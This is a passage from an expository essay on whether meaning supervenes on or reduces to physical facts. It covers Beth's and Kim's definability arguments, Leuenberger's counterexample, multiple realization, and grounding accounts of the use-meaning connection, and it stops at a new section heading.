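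Geoffrey Hellman and Frank Thompson argued in a 1975 paper on physicalism that physical facts could determine all the others without everything being definable in physical terms. Beth's theorem concerns *all* the models of a theory, whereas a physicalist cares only about those that represent genuine possibilities. Any consistent first-order theory rich enough to contain arithmetic has non-standard models, which have extra "numbers" after all the ordinary ones. A physicalist can reasonably exclude these. But the models that remain may not be exactly the models of any first-order theory, in which case Beth's theorem does not apply.

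One of their examples, as Butterfield reports it, involves a semantic property. Suppose we assign a number to every sentence of arithmetic and let "Tr" apply to the numbers of the true ones. Fixing the ordinary numbers and the operations of addition and multiplication fixes which sentences are true, and so which numbers are Tr. But Tarski proved that no formula of arithmetic defines this property. If we also allow non-standard models, Tarski's result and Beth's together imply that the arithmetical vocabulary does not even implicitly define "Tr". Whether truth in arithmetic supervenes on arithmetic therefore depends on which structures we allow.

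The example rules out only finite definitions of "Tr", so it does not affect Kim's result. There is an infinite definition, which begins "x is the number of S₁, and S₁; or x is the number of S₂, and S₂" and continues through all the sentences of arithmetic.

Philosophers disagree about how seriously to take the non-standard models. Brandom (2006), in a set of seminar notes titled *Naturalism Week 2*, agrees with Kim in suspecting a false subtlety here. It does seem odd for an argument about meaning to depend on non-standard numbers, but a supervenience thesis is about possible worlds and Beth's theorem is about models, so anyone who applies the theorem to the thesis has to argue that the worlds correspond to the models. Van Benthem agrees that we need an argument for introducing a first-order language and a background theory into the philosophical debate. He adds that some non-classical logics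 lack the property that Beth proved for first-order logic, but that nobody should adopt such a logic merely to avoid reduction.

### More sets of worlds than sentences

Christian List has given a quicker argument that supervenience does not guarantee a finite definition. Any infinite collection of worlds has more subcollections than there are whole numbers, but an ordinary language has only as many sentences as there are whole numbers. So for almost every subcollection, no physical sentence is true in exactly the worlds it contains. Supervenience guarantees that there is some collection of physical worlds in which Ruth means addition, but not that any physical sentence is true in exactly those worlds.

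Suppose there is one world for each whole number n, containing exactly n particles. Our language has the sentence "there are exactly n particles" for each n, and we can combine finitely many of these sentences with "and", "or" and "not". Every sentence we can build is true in only finitely many worlds, or in all but finitely many. "The number of particles is even" is true in infinitely many worlds and false in infinitely many, so no sentence in the language is equivalent to it. Yet whether the number is even supervenes on the number of particles, because two worlds that differ in the first must differ in the second.

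The counting argument alone is weak evidence about meaning. There are also only as many semantic sentences as whole numbers, and the collections of worlds they describe are not a random sample. For instance, almost all sets of numbers lack a definition in arithmetic, but the primes and the squares have one. To show that "Ruth means addition" has no finite physical equivalent, we would need a reason that concerns meaning.

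Dewar (2018), in *Supervenience, Reduction, and Translation*, examines List's argument and looks for further constraints on supervenience that would restore reducibility. In propositional logic, where sentences have no internal structure beyond "and", "or" and "not", topological constraints, which concern closeness and continuity, do so. If we add a world with infinitely many particles to the particle example, worlds with more and more particles approach it, in the sense that any given sentence of the language eventually has the same truth value in them as in the infinite world. But the truth value of "the number is even" keeps switching, so a topological constraint can exclude it. For first-order theories, Dewar derives constraints from the theory of ultraproducts, which are models built by combining infinitely many others, so that a sentence is true in the ultraproduct if it is true in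 "most" of them, in a technical sense.

In *Extending List's Levels*, Dewar, Fletcher and Hudetz propose two conditions that are together enough for supervenience to guarantee a definition. The first is that the two languages agree on whatever they can express in any vocabulary they share. The second, which they call joint characterizability, is roughly that a single description covers both levels and how one supervenes on the other.

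The second condition is hard to meet for physics and meaning. Bridge laws linking the two would give us such a joint description, but the dispute between the reductionist and her opponent is over whether there are any such laws to state. Hellman and Thompson reject a similar assumption when they deny that the possible worlds are exactly the models of some first-order theory.

### From individuals to whole worlds

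If the definition may be infinitely long, these points about finite sentences don't matter. But Kim's proof also requires strong supervenience, and the plausible thesis is that meaning supervenes globally, since what a speaker means depends on much outside her. Kim conjectured that the difference between global and strong supervenience wouldn't matter if the base could include extrinsic properties defined with "some", "every" and "is identical with". Robert Stalnaker and Frank Jackson independently argued that he was right. Leuenberger calls their argument the Jackson–Stalnaker argument. Applied to Ruth, it runs as follows.

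1. Take a world in which Ruth means addition. Write out a complete physical description of it, with the variable x for Ruth and a different variable for each other thing. Add that nothing else exists.
2. Put "there are things y₁, y₂, ... such that" in front, so that only x remains free. Where W is the complete description, the result is

   ∃y₁∃y₂... [W(x, y₁, y₂, ...) & ∀z(z = x or z = y₁ or z = y₂ or ...)].

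Ruth, who means addition, has the extrinsic physical property of occupying her place in a world physically exactly like hers. If anyone in any world has this property, some mapping between that world and Ruth's preserves the whole physical base and pairs that person with Ruth. By global supervenience, the mapping also preserves meaning, so that person means addition too. We can do the same for every possible speaker who means addition and join the resulting conditions with "or".

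The disjunction is then true of exactly those who mean addition, in every world. Each disjunct describes an entire universe, so if a world with one more ammonia molecule in Saturn's rings contains a Ruth who means addition, the definition includes a separate disjunct for it.

The language needs infinite strings of quantifiers as well as infinite conjunctions and disjunctions. Glanzberg could use finite strings of quantifiers only by assuming that no possible world contains uncountably many things. That assumption fails if some worlds have a continuous space whose points count as things.

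### Leuenberger's counterexample

The last step of the Jackson–Stalnaker argument has a gap. In the infinitary language we can form the disjunction of any *set* of formulas, however large, but some collections are too large to be sets. The infinite sizes are an example, since for any set of them there is a size larger than all its members. If possible worlds come in every size, there are too many complete descriptions of worlds to form a set, so we cannot join them all with "or". Leuenberger proves that the properties definable from a given set of base relations form a set if and only if there is an upper limit on the size of worlds.

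Leuenberger thinks there is no limit on how many things a possible world can contain. According to a popular principle about what is possible, for any objects in any worlds, there is a world that contains any number of duplicates of them. So for any proposed limit, there is a world with more duplicates of David Lewis than the limit allows. Lewis once restricted the principle because he believed it led to a contradiction, but he later found Daniel Nolan's case against the restriction fairly persuasive. Leuenberger adds that if there were a limit, it would be a necessary truth that there are fewer things than a certain infinite number. We couldn't know this by reasoning alone, yet it is unlike the accepted examples of such truths, like "water is H2O", which involve names or terms for natural kinds.

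Leuenberger also constructs a relation that globally supervenes on a base without being definable from it, since a gap in an argument does not show that its conclusion is false. He starts with an example about knives and forks on a table. In first-order logic, we can say that there are 17 of each, or that there are either 17 of each or 18 of each. To say with such a disjunction that there are as many knives as forks, whatever the number, we would need a disjunct for every whole number, but first-order disjunctions are finite. We can form that disjunction in the infinitary language, but a similar problem arises at a larger scale.

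Suppose there are two kinds of particle, F-particles and G-particles. The particles of each kind come into existence one after another in a well-ordered series, so any group of them has an earliest member. Such a series can include a particle that comes after infinitely many others. The base contains two properties, being an F-particle and being a G-particle, and two relations, coming earlier among the Fs and coming earlier among the Gs. No relation in the base connects an F with a G.

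The supervening relation, S, holds between an F-particle and a G-particle that come into existence at the same time. In Leuenberger's story, the particles' natures determine whether this happens. If the two series have the same order, so that we can pair them off from first to last with nothing left over, each F appears at the same time as its partner. Otherwise, no F ever appears at the same time as a G.

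S supervenes globally on the base because two well-ordered series can match in only one way. The first member of one must go with the first member of the other, the second with the second, and so on. The order of the Fs and the order of the Gs therefore determine which Fs, if any, bear S to which Gs, so any mapping between worlds that preserves the base also preserves S.

The obvious definition of S would have a disjunct for each possible order: both series have *this* order and x and y hold corresponding places, or both have *that* order and x and y hold corresponding places, and so on. But there are too many orders to form a set. It is harder to show that no other formula defines S, and for this Leuenberger adapts Jerome Malitz's 1971 proof that the infinitary language lacks the Beth property.

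Any candidate formula Φ(x, y), however long, has a definite size. We can therefore choose a world in which the Fs and the Gs form matching series whose length exceeds what Φ can discriminate. By a version of the Löwenheim–Skolem theorem, a standard result about the limits of what formulas can distinguish, there is a smaller series of Gs that makes the same sentences true, up to a level of complexity well above that of Φ. A second world contains the original Fs and this smaller series of Gs. Because no base relation links Fs to Gs, whether anything satisfies Φ depends only on what is true of the Fs and what is true of the Gs, taken separately. So either some pair satisfies Φ in both worlds or no pair does in either. But some particles stand in the relation S in the first world, where the series match, and none do in the second, where they differ in size, so Φ does not define S.

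A reductionist might object that physics contains no such particles. Leuenberger replies that the principle he is attacking covers all properties, including gerrymandered ones, so an artificial example is enough to refute it. He grants that the Jackson–Stalnaker argument works for properties that things can have only in worlds with our laws of nature, if those laws limit how many things there are. But he doubts that mental and moral properties are restricted to such worlds. Meaning addition does not seem to be restricted to them either, since someone in a much larger universe could presumably mean addition.

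Another response is to use a stronger language. If we quantify over relations as well as things, we can define S in one line: x bears S to y if and only if some order-preserving pairing of the Fs with the Gs pairs x with y. Leuenberger objects that this definition is impredicative, because S is itself one of the relations we are quantifying over. He has no general objection to impredicative definitions, but thinks they do not serve the reductionist's purpose. Similarly, van Benthem calls the "reduction" that second-order logic provides harmless, since a routine trick turns an implicit definition into an explicit one. It is not obvious that a reductionist should accept these objections. The one-line definition is the natural way to explain S to someone who knows only the base, and it is far more illuminating than any list of orders.

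Whatever the verdict on S, the example does not make it likely that meaning is indefinable. Leuenberger acknowledges that it gives non-reductive physicalists only an opening, and that they still need to explain how mental or moral properties resemble S. He advises reductionists to return to strong supervenience, with a carefully chosen set of extrinsic properties in the base. They might propose that what a speaker means depends on at most a fixed number of things around her. Kim's original proof would then yield a definition that holds in worlds of every size. The proposal is plausible for Ruth, but her opponents could question whether it is true of all possible speakers. A linguistic community could presumably be of any size, and the reference of "elm" may depend on experts anywhere in it.

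### Multiple realization and the word "or"

In "Special Sciences" (1974), Jerry Fodor argued that a disjunctive physical definition, such as there might be for "means addition", does not reduce one science to another. His example was money. Economists have laws about monetary exchange, but coins, banknotes, strings of shells and signed cheques have nothing interesting in common physically. This is an example of multiple realization, in which things with different underlying physical properties share a higher-level property. We could write "coin or banknote or string of shells or ..." in physical terms, but Fodor thought that this disjunction would not pick out a kind that figures in the laws of physics. A statement linking money to it would therefore not be a bridge law, even if it happened to be true of everything.

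Putnam made a related point about explanation. A round peg one inch in diameter will not go through a square hole with a diagonal of one inch, because the peg and the board are rigid and the hole is too narrow. This explanation works equally well for metal, wood and glass. A description of every particle in one particular peg would leave out what all these cases share. Brandom quotes Ned Block's comment that the particle-level account has its own advantages, since it explains why the peg is rigid and what happens when a peg crumbles.

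In 1992, Kim used multiple realization to argue against the philosophers who had relied on it. Jade is two minerals, jadeite and nephrite. If many samples of jade are green but all happen to be jadeite, they give us no reason to expect nephrite to be green. Observations of jade as such therefore do not support generalizations about jade. If pain is equally disjunctive, Kim argued, there are no laws about pain as such either, and psychology is not a unified science. We should instead expect local reductions, such as one for human pain, one for reptilian pain and one for Martian pain.

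On this view there might be one physical account of what it is for humans to mean addition and another for Martians. Brandom thinks Kim underestimates how many accounts he would need, since a single belief might require a different one for each individual at each time. Block objects that local reductions leave out what all pain states have in common that makes them pain. We can likewise ask what the human and Martian states have in common that makes them both states of meaning addition.

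Brandom also defends the possibility of higher-level laws with the example of a valve. Valves can be made of very different materials, but their relations to pumps and filters stay the same, so what looks like a mere disjunction at one level can be a good kind at another. We also can't tell from a term's wording whether the kind it applies to is objectionably disjunctive. "Jade" is a single word for two minerals, while "African or non-African emerald" contains an "or" but applies to a single kind.

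In a 1999 paper, Elliott Sober challenged the assumption that a disjunctive derivation cannot explain a law. Suppose that people who mean addition tend to give correct answers, and that there are three physical ways of meaning addition. If neuroscientists can derive that tendency from each of the three, combining the derivations gives the general law. Sober asked whether we should call a law inexplicable because its derivation is "peppered with the word 'or'". Butterfield considers this decisive. He adds that an explanation in higher-level terms, like Putnam's explanation of the peg, is compatible with one in lower-level terms, and that both can be important.

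Sober's reply is convincing about laws. The three derivations would explain why people who mean addition tend to answer correctly, but not why these three physical conditions, and no others, are ways of meaning addition. Kim's construction cannot explain that either. We had to know who means addition to decide which profiles to put into the disjunction, so the disjunction, like Field's list of valences, only records what we already knew.

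Jackson thinks that something must unite the cases in the disjunction. People learn a word from a limited number of examples, then apply it to new cases, usually in agreement with one another. If the cases had nothing in common except that each appears somewhere in an infinite disjunction, it would be a mystery how people do this. So the cases must share a pattern that finite creatures can grasp. In the example with C and D, the pattern is D.

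van Benthem also makes a good deal depend on what we can grasp. An explicit definition, he suggests, constrains us only if we or others can understand and use it, and one that is too unwieldy for beings with limited powers need not worry an anti-reductionist. He therefore proposes to study how complex the definitions that Beth's theorem provides have to be, with the help of work in computational logic. So far philosophers have applied the theorem in scattered ways, and he finds no single research programme behind them.

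Even if Jackson is right that there is a pattern, it need not be visible in physical terms. We can recognize a valve by what it does without knowing what it is made of, and we might likewise recognize that Ruth means addition from the role "plus" plays when she counts, shops and corrects mistakes. If we can describe that role without mentioning meaning, the pattern gives a reductionist what the disjunction did not. But perhaps we see what the cases have in common only because we already interpret what people say. If so, someone who knew all the physical facts but had no concept of meaning might find no pattern in the disjuncts.

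## Explaining why semantic facts covary with physical facts

Even a list of all the physical conditions, in every possible world, under which a speaker means addition by "plus" would not explain why those conditions go with that meaning. Simon Blackburn raised this kind of problem for moral properties, notably in *Spreading the Word* (1984), and Stephen Schiffer raised it for mental properties in *Remnants of Meaning* (1987). Schiffer recalled that many philosophers had rejected G. E. Moore's non-natural goodness as obscure, even though Moore thought goodness covaries with natural properties. He found it ironic that philosophers now cited the same kind of covariation to make irreducible mental properties respectable.

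Terence Horgan turned the complaint into a requirement in "From Supervenience to Superdupervenience" (1993). Materialists (or physicalists) who hold that some properties supervene on the physical must be able to explain why they do, in terms a materialist can accept. Supervenience that meets this requirement is called superdupervenience, a word the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits to William Lycan.

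### Moore's goodness and the emergentists

Horgan compared supervenience in the philosophy of mind with two older views whose defenders could accept supervenience without being materialists. One was Moore's view that goodness is a simple property, distinct from any property the natural sciences study. Moore also held that exactly similar things must be equally good, but he did not explain why.

The British emergentists, such as C. D. Broad in the 1920s, held the other view. Broad thought that complex things can have fundamental properties that their parts lack. On his view, basic laws attach these properties to particular arrangements of parts, so the same arrangement always brings the same emergent property. If these laws are contingent, emergent properties covary with physical ones only in worlds with our laws. But an emergentist could hold that the laws are true in every possible world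 without becoming a materialist. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes Jessica Wilson's argument that we cannot use the difference between nomological and metaphysical necessity to distinguish emergence from closer relations.

A follower of Moore could likewise say that meaning addition is a simple, non-physical property, and that every physical duplicate of our world contains a Ruth who has it. A dualist who believes in necessary connections holds this view, and Melnyk explains why it is not physicalism. If physical states caused states of an immaterial soul, nobody would conclude that the soul's states were therefore physical. Melnyk asks why it should matter if the physical states necessitate them in some non-causal way instead.

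Melnyk also imagines two people who differ physically only in that one is slightly closer to a distant galaxy, and only the closer one can think. Strong supervenience permits this. If we had a theory of why thought depends on such distances, the case would be odd but unproblematic. If this dependence is a brute fact, we have not yet found any sense in which thinking is physical. Melnyk accepts that "we can abide a mystery, and sometimes we must", but he argues that a physicalist who leaves this one unexplained has not yet stated a form of physicalism.

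### Laws, concepts, roles and identities

Physicists cite a law to explain why a metal's electrical and thermal conductivities vary together. A law linking use to meaning would similarly explain why people in our world who use "plus" alike, in similar surroundings, mean the same by it. But if that law is basic, it is the kind of law emergentists posit. If it follows from the laws of physics, the explanation lies in the derivation, which we need to see.

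Blackburn explained the supervenience of moral properties differently. We use moral judgments to choose between things on the basis of their natural features, and they would be no help if we could praise one act and condemn another exactly like it. Blackburn could appeal to this purpose because he did not think that moral talk mainly serves to describe moral facts. Our practice of ascribing meanings may have a similar rule. We go by what people say and do in their surroundings, so an interpreter who ascribed different meanings to two speakers alike in all these respects would break the rule. This explains why interpreters must be consistent, but if Ruth means addition whether or not anyone interprets her, we still need to know why the facts about meaning conform to the rule. Greenberg (2014), in *Troubles for Content II*, mentions supervenience that holds "because of a rule of discourse"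 as a possible case in which the base facts do not make the other facts obtain.

Horgan asked which facts, apart from physical facts and laws, a materialist's explanation may cite. Facts about the meanings of higher-level words are natural candidates. For example, physicists can explain why a sample with a certain molecular structure is liquid, given that "liquid" applies to whatever flows and takes the shape of its container. This strategy has a special difficulty when the higher-level facts are themselves semantic, because we would be explaining why semantic facts covary with physical ones by citing another semantic fact, namely what the word "means" means.

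A functional account explains the covariation better. If a brain state plays the role that defines what it is to mean addition, it will do so in any world with the same physical laws and the same relevant surroundings, so meaning will covary with the physical. Melnyk favours this approach but warns non-reductive physicalists that an explanation good enough to turn supervenience into physicalism may also be a reduction, or supply the materials for one. The supervenience claim would still be true, but it would be an "idle wheel", because the account of how physical states realize meaning would provide the whole explanation.

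An identity explains the covariation most directly. If meaning addition is the same property as being in physical condition B, there are no longer two properties whose necessary connection needs explaining. That answers Schiffer and Horgan's demand for an explanation, but the reductionist still has to justify the identity statement.

The reductionist must also explain why "means addition" picks out B and not one of the many physical conditions that differ from B only in rare cases. The corresponding question about "water" has a reasonable answer, since speakers use the word for whatever is the same liquid as the stuff in their lakes. Because "means addition" is itself an expression, the reductionist's own theory of meaning has to supply an answer of this kind for "means". This is no more circular than a dictionary having an entry for "dictionary". It is still a useful test, because a theory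 of reference that assigned the wrong property to the word "refers" would have a serious problem.

### Ground

Many philosophers doubt that meaning addition is identical with any single physical condition, because people and Martians might mean it in physically different ways. Some of them hope that ground can explain the covariation without an identity. One fact grounds another when the second obtains in virtue of the first. A cup is red in virtue of being scarlet, for example, and there is no causal process by which its being scarlet produces its being red. Most accounts of ground include the following principles, although philosophers have challenged several of them:

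- No fact grounds itself.
- If A grounds B, then B does not ground A.
- If A grounds B and B grounds C, then A grounds C.
- If A fully grounds B, then B obtains in every world in which A does.

A fact can also be a partial ground. The fact that Ruth is awake partly grounds the fact that she is awake and hungry, but does not fully ground it.

The last of the four principles makes ground relevant here. If some physical fact fully grounds Ruth's meaning addition, then she means addition in every world where that fact obtains, and the ground explains why. Sider (2020), in *Ground grounded*, uses the example of New York City, which is a city because of some very complicated quantum-mechanical fact. It may be necessary that if this fact obtains, New York is a city. But perhaps this conditional is necessary only because quantum-mechanical facts give rise to facts about cities. In that case, its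 necessity can't explain the connection between them.

Ground also differs from supervenience in that a ground can't contain anything irrelevant. If we add the number of Jupiter's moons to the supervenience base, semantic facts still covary with it, but the enlarged base is not a ground. Ground also differs from dependence in the sense that one fact would not have obtained without the other. If Ruth means addition, that grounds the fact that somebody means addition, but somebody still would if Ruth had never been born.

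Sider argues that ground only seems to make multiple realization easy to handle, and that negative facts show this. One physical condition can ground Ruth's meaning addition and quite a different one can ground a Martian's, and we can state either claim without a disjunction of all the possible conditions. But suppose that Otto does not mean addition by "plus". The fact that he means quaddition is not enough to ground this, because a word can have two meanings. A complete physical description of Otto and his universe would be enough, but it would include countless irrelevant details, such as the state of the centre of Alpha Centauri. The natural answer is that Otto is in none of the conditions that suffice for meaning addition. To say this, we need either the negation of the long disjunction or a definition that covers all the conditions. In the case Sider discusses, being a table, he thinks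 a functional definition is more likely than a disjunction.

### Ontological innocence

Philosophers have also hoped to use ground to explain "nothing over and above". David Armstrong claimed that "What supervenes is no addition to being" and called it an ontological free lunch. *Grounding and the Myth of Ontological Innocence* quotes Jonathan Schaffer, who takes Armstrong to mean that whatever depends on something else is not fundamental and so does not add to the fundamental things. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the idea's appeal with a metaphor borrowed from Kripke, in which God has no more work to do once she has fixed the base properties, and could not prevent the others even if she tried.

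Ockham's Razor is the principle that we should not multiply entities without necessity. In "What Not to Multiply Without Necessity" (2015), Schaffer proposed a new version, the Laser, which applies only to *fundamental* entities. In *The Razor and the Laser*, Fiddaman and Rodriguez-Pereyra see a deep insight behind this, the distinction between what a theory commits us to and what counts against it. If we accept the Laser, a theory can commit us to derivative entities without their counting against it. Karen Bennett defends a similar view in *Making Things Up* (2017).

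In Schaffer's main example, a physicist named Esther has a successful theory with a hundred kinds of fundamental particle. Another physicist, Feng, then discovers that these particles are all made of ten kinds of string. Feng's theory is clearly an improvement, but it includes both the strings and the particles, for a total of a hundred and ten kinds of thing. It is worse than Esther's theory if we count everything, but much better if we count only what is fundamental.

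Fiddaman and Rodriguez-Pereyra reject Schaffer's arguments for the Laser. We can resist the one about Feng, because the Razor tells us only not to multiply entities *without necessity*. Feng has excellent reason to believe in both the strings and the particles, and we can attribute his theory's superiority to how much it explains and unifies. In an abstract for the AAP Conference (2026), one speaker asks whether "nothing over and above" picks out a significant relation or merely signals a lack of ontological commitment. That question matters for Schaffer and Bennett, since they accept the commitment and deny only that it counts against a theory.

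Even if the Laser is correct, it does little to show that Ruth's meaning addition is nothing over and above her physical condition. The Laser is a rule for comparing theories once we know which of their entities are fundamental. Moore's follower regards meaning addition as fundamental, so by the Laser it counts against her theory. A physicalist avoids this objection only if meaning really is derivative, which is the point in dispute. If the connection between use and meaning is itself fundamental, it also counts against a theory, even if the meaning does not.

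### Wilson's objection

Jessica Wilson argued in "No Work for a Theory of Grounding" (2014) that to say one thing grounds another is to say too little. She calls the general relation "Grounding", with a capital letter, and contrasts it with various specific "small-g" relations. In Leiter Reports' *Richard Marshall interviews Jessica Wilson (Toronto)* (2021), she lists some of these, including identity, realization, and the relations of part to whole and determinate to determinable (as of scarlet to red). She says that metaphysicians of science and mind have known since the 1970s that necessity and conceptual connections are not enough for dependence, and have studied these specific relations at length. According to *A Defense on the Usefulness of ‘Big-G’ Grounding*, Wilson contends that explanations that mention only Grounding are impoverished compared with those that cite the specific relations.

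Consider the claim that Ruth's use of "plus" grounds her meaning addition. Here are some of the things that it might amount to:

- Her pattern of use might be a specific way of meaning addition, as scarlet is a specific way of being red.
- Her use might be part of a larger whole, such as her community's practice, that includes her meaning what she does.
- The state of her brain that underlies her use might realize her meaning addition, in the sense that the causal powers of meaning addition are some of the powers of that state. The brain state can also warm her scalp, for example, while meaning addition helps only with sums.

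These proposals conflict. The last makes it fairly clear how Ruth's meaning addition could help cause her to say "125", because it contributes powers that her brain state already has. Saying only that use grounds meaning leaves this open, and Wilson complains that it even leaves open whether the grounded property is distinct from its ground.

Ground may still be a useful notion despite this objection. Someone may have good reason to think that everything depends on the physical without knowing how, and it helps to have a word for what she believes. Similarly, we can say that something causes a disease before we know whether it is a virus or a poison. Shamik Dasgupta, in *Constitutive Explanation* (2017), asks how little one could mean by "ground" and still find it important. He considers a version on which ground is relative to persons or cultures, though he doesn't argue that this version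 is the best. A notion this modest may well survive Wilson's criticism. But if we say that Ruth's use grounds her meaning addition, we still need to explain why her use goes with addition and not with quaddition.

Melnyk distinguishes two conceptions of ground in *Grounding And The Formulation Of Physicalism*. Dasgupta identifies ground with a kind of explanation, while others treat it as a primitive relation. If ground is a kind of explanation, then claiming that use grounds meaning requires some reason to think that use explains meaning. If ground is a primitive relation, the claim is easier to make, but it is harder to see why Schiffer would find ground less obscure than supervenience. A related worry concerns consciousness. According to *Grounding Physicalism and the Explanatory Gap* (Blog of the APA, 2018), the view that physical facts ground mental facts leaves an explanatory gap between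 them.

### What grounds the fact that use grounds meaning?

Let U be the fact that Ruth uses "plus" as she does, together with any relevant facts about her surroundings and community, and let M be the fact that she means addition by "plus". Suppose U grounds M. Then it is a further fact that U grounds M, and we can ask whether anything grounds that fact.

Sider argues that something must ground the fact that U grounds M. He defends a principle he calls Purity, which says that ungrounded facts involve only fundamental concepts. He says one could surely tell the ultimate story of the universe without mentioning cities. Most physicalists would say the same about meaning, as Fodor did when he left aboutness out of the physicists' final catalogue. But the fact that U grounds M involves meaning. If that fact has no ground, then meaning addition belongs in the ultimate story, as part of the link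 between use and meaning.

If some fact X₂ grounds the fact that U grounds M, a regress begins: some X₃ grounds the fact that X₂ grounds *that*, and so on forever. Sider thinks this is harmless. The regress is only an endless series of questions, each with its own answer, much as we could ask what accounts for the existence of one number, then of a second, and so on. It would be worrying if U itself rested on another fact, which rested on another, without end, because then one might doubt that anything had a foundation. It is still difficult to say what the answers to the questions in Sider's series are.

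Karen Bennett and Louis deRosset give the simplest answer, that U itself grounds the fact that U grounds M. Sider objects that U contains nothing about grounding. What grounds the fact that Harry met Sally must include some connection between them, not just facts about Harry. Dasgupta makes a similar complaint. Suppose that Ruth's use of "plus" grounds not only the fact that she means addition but also the fact that she is talkative. On the simple answer, the two links have the same ground, although one must surely have something to do with meaning and the other with talkativeness. The answer also doesn't help against Kripke's sceptic, who can say that U grounds Ruth's meaning *quaddition*, and that U also grounds the fact that it does.

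Dasgupta's own answer, in a 2014 paper, appeals to essence, or what it is to be something. What grounds the fact that U grounds M is U together with a fact about the nature of meaning addition, such as this one:

It is essential to meaning addition that anyone who uses a word in way U means addition by it.

This fact also involves meaning, so we have to ask what grounds it. Dasgupta answers that it is *autonomous*, meaning that it is not the sort of fact that can have a ground. He compares it to a definition in an axiomatic system. It would be a mistake to try to prove the definition from the axioms, but the lack of a proof does not make it another axiom.

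Sider is not persuaded. He argues that a definition is not a theorem because logicians deliberately restrict proofs to sentences of a certain language. Metaphysicians have not restricted what they try to explain in this way, so we can also ask what explains a fact about essence. If nothing explains the fact about what it is to be a city, he thinks, God would have had to decree that fact when creating the world, and surely she did not need to think about cities to create it. Raven (2024) is closer to Dasgupta. He holds that physicalism requires only what he calls circumstantial facts to have a physical basis that does not involve anything non-physical. Facts about how the physical accounts for everything else are not circumstantial, so they can involve the non-physical without refuting physicalism.

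Dasgupta's answer is attractive when we know what the thing in question is. If someone understands that a vixen is a female fox, it would be odd for them to ask what makes female foxes vixens. But we do not know what it is to mean addition, and the sceptic can propose the rival claim that it is essential to meaning *quaddition* that anyone who uses a word in way U means quaddition by it. Even if the true claim has no ground, we need some reason to accept it instead of its rival, and that reason would have to come from a theory of meaning.

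Greenberg reaches a similar conclusion by another route. If to be F is to be G, then some other fact can make a thing F only by making it G. For example, the killing of a certain man was a regicide partly because of complicated social facts. Those facts matter because a regicide is the killing of a king, and whether somebody is a king depends on his relations to other people. A theorist who merely discovered through thought experiments that regicide depends on social facts would be right, but would not have explained why it does.

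In Greenberg's view, many theorists of meaning say what determines content without explaining why it does. David Lewis argued that words tend to refer to natural properties because without some such constraint their reference would be radically indeterminate. But he did not give an account of what content is that would explain why naturalness helps determine it. Paul Horwich holds that each word gets its meaning from the basic fact about its use that explains the rest of its use. He denies that a general nature of meaning lies behind this, so it appears to be a coincidence that "dog", "electron" and "plus" all get their meanings in the same way.

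The question is more pressing when there are two ways to mean the same thing. Ruth can do sums for herself, but a young pupil might mean addition by "plus" mostly because he defers to his teacher. What is it to mean addition, if both ability and deference can ground it? Greenberg describes three possibilities. Meaning might be disjunctive, like jade. It might have a single nature that explains why different facts can ground it, just as people's responses might explain why surfaces that reflect light very differently are the same shade of blue. Or it might be impossible to say completely what meaning is. The same may be true of obligation, even though we can say in each case why someone has an obligation.

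He illustrates the unified option with the view that having a concept is being answerable to certain standards. Ruth's competence and the pupil's deference could then both ground a speaker's meaning addition, since either can make the speaker answerable to the standard by which 68 plus 57 is 125. This would explain why such different facts matter without our having to reduce standards to anything physical. For that reason, it does not satisfy Horgan's requirement by itself. A physicalist would still want to know why standards covary with physical facts.

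### Patterns, definitions and brute connections

Sider questions the assumption that there must be a neat formula for what grounds the fact that U grounds M. We do not expect a formula for what grounds the fact that New York is a city, and we can talk sensibly about causes without an analysis of causation. He suggests that several kinds of facts may together ground a grounding fact, including general patterns (such as that people who use "plus" in way U mean addition), necessary truths, and facts about which things are fundamental.

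This may be right, but it creates a problem for using ground to explain supervenience. If the necessary covariation of use and meaning is part of what grounds the fact that use grounds meaning, we cannot use that fact to explain the covariation. Sider notes a possible tension of this kind in a footnote. Leaving necessary truths out of the list of what grounds that fact would avoid the circle, but the remaining items would have to explain more of why use grounds meaning.

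Sider also shows how a necessary truth about a higher-level property might have a ground that does not mention the property. Adapted to meaning, his suggestion starts from a correct metaphysical definition of meaning addition, which for simplicity we can take to be a list of physical conditions. Consider the claim that necessarily, someone means addition if and only if they are in B₁ or B₂ or B₃, and so on. If we replace "means addition" with its definition, we get:

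Necessarily, someone is in B₁ or B₂ or B₃ ... if and only if they are in B₁ or B₂ or B₃ ...

This is a logical truth, and Sider suggests that it could ground the original claim, even if we could discover that claim only by investigation. If so, the covariation is not brute. But this explanation relies on the definition, and a list that is merely correct in every world may not be a definition in this sense. Sider adds that some philosophers would consider such a definition an identity. On that view, the appeal to ground leads back to the reductionist's explanation.

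Perhaps the connection between use and meaning has no further explanation. Moran, in *Grounding physicalism and “Moorean” connections*, develops a view of this kind about experience. He says that the natures of two properties often explain why one grounds the other, as with scarlet and red. But the nature of pain is plausibly just how it feels, which has nothing to do with the brain. Moran proposes that a brain state can still ground pain, because substantive laws of grounding connect the two. A philosopher could similarly hold that such a law connects Ruth's use with addition, although nothing in the nature of either property requires it.

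Moran acknowledges that this looks very like dualism with laws of nature. He reports that Adam Pautz thinks the difference is not deep, while Schaffer defends it. Rosen, whom Moran quotes, says that for the dualist, neural facts merely cause conscious states according to contingent laws, whereas for the physicalist they ground those states and so necessitate them. But an emergentist who takes her laws to be necessary would agree that neural facts necessitate conscious states. She would then disagree with the physicalist only about whether the word "ground" applies, which raises Melnyk's question about the soul again.

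A better defence of brute connections is Schaffer's argument that they are everywhere. Even to get from two hydrogen atoms and an oxygen atom to a water molecule, he argues, we need a principle about when things compose something further, which we cannot derive by pure reason. If a physicalist can accept that principle without explanation, why not one about meaning? This is a fair reply to anyone who demands that every necessary connection have an explanation. But the principle of composition is easier to accept because it is general, covering tables, molecules and planets alike without mentioning any of them in particular. A law that connects pattern U with addition concerns a single meaning, and we would need another law for multiplication and another for "elm". To be comparable, a law of meaning would have to specify in general how to get from any pattern of use to what a word means. Anyone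 who could state that law would already have much of a theory of meaning.

One can also reject the question. In *Model-Based Semantics*, Salis (2025) proposes to do without facts that constitute meaning, a position close to Quine's scepticism about meaning. Semantic theories are then models that serve different purposes, which helps explain why they appear to disagree about metaphysics. A linguist could assign addition to Ruth's "plus" because the model is useful, without supposing that her use makes it true that she means addition. But a model that assigns quaddition fits everything Ruth has said so far just as well, so the linguist needs a reason to prefer addition. If the reason is only that addition is simpler to work with, Kripke's sceptic can accept it, because he never denied that it is convenient to describe Ruth as adding.

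## Whether facts about meaning must be deducible from physical facts

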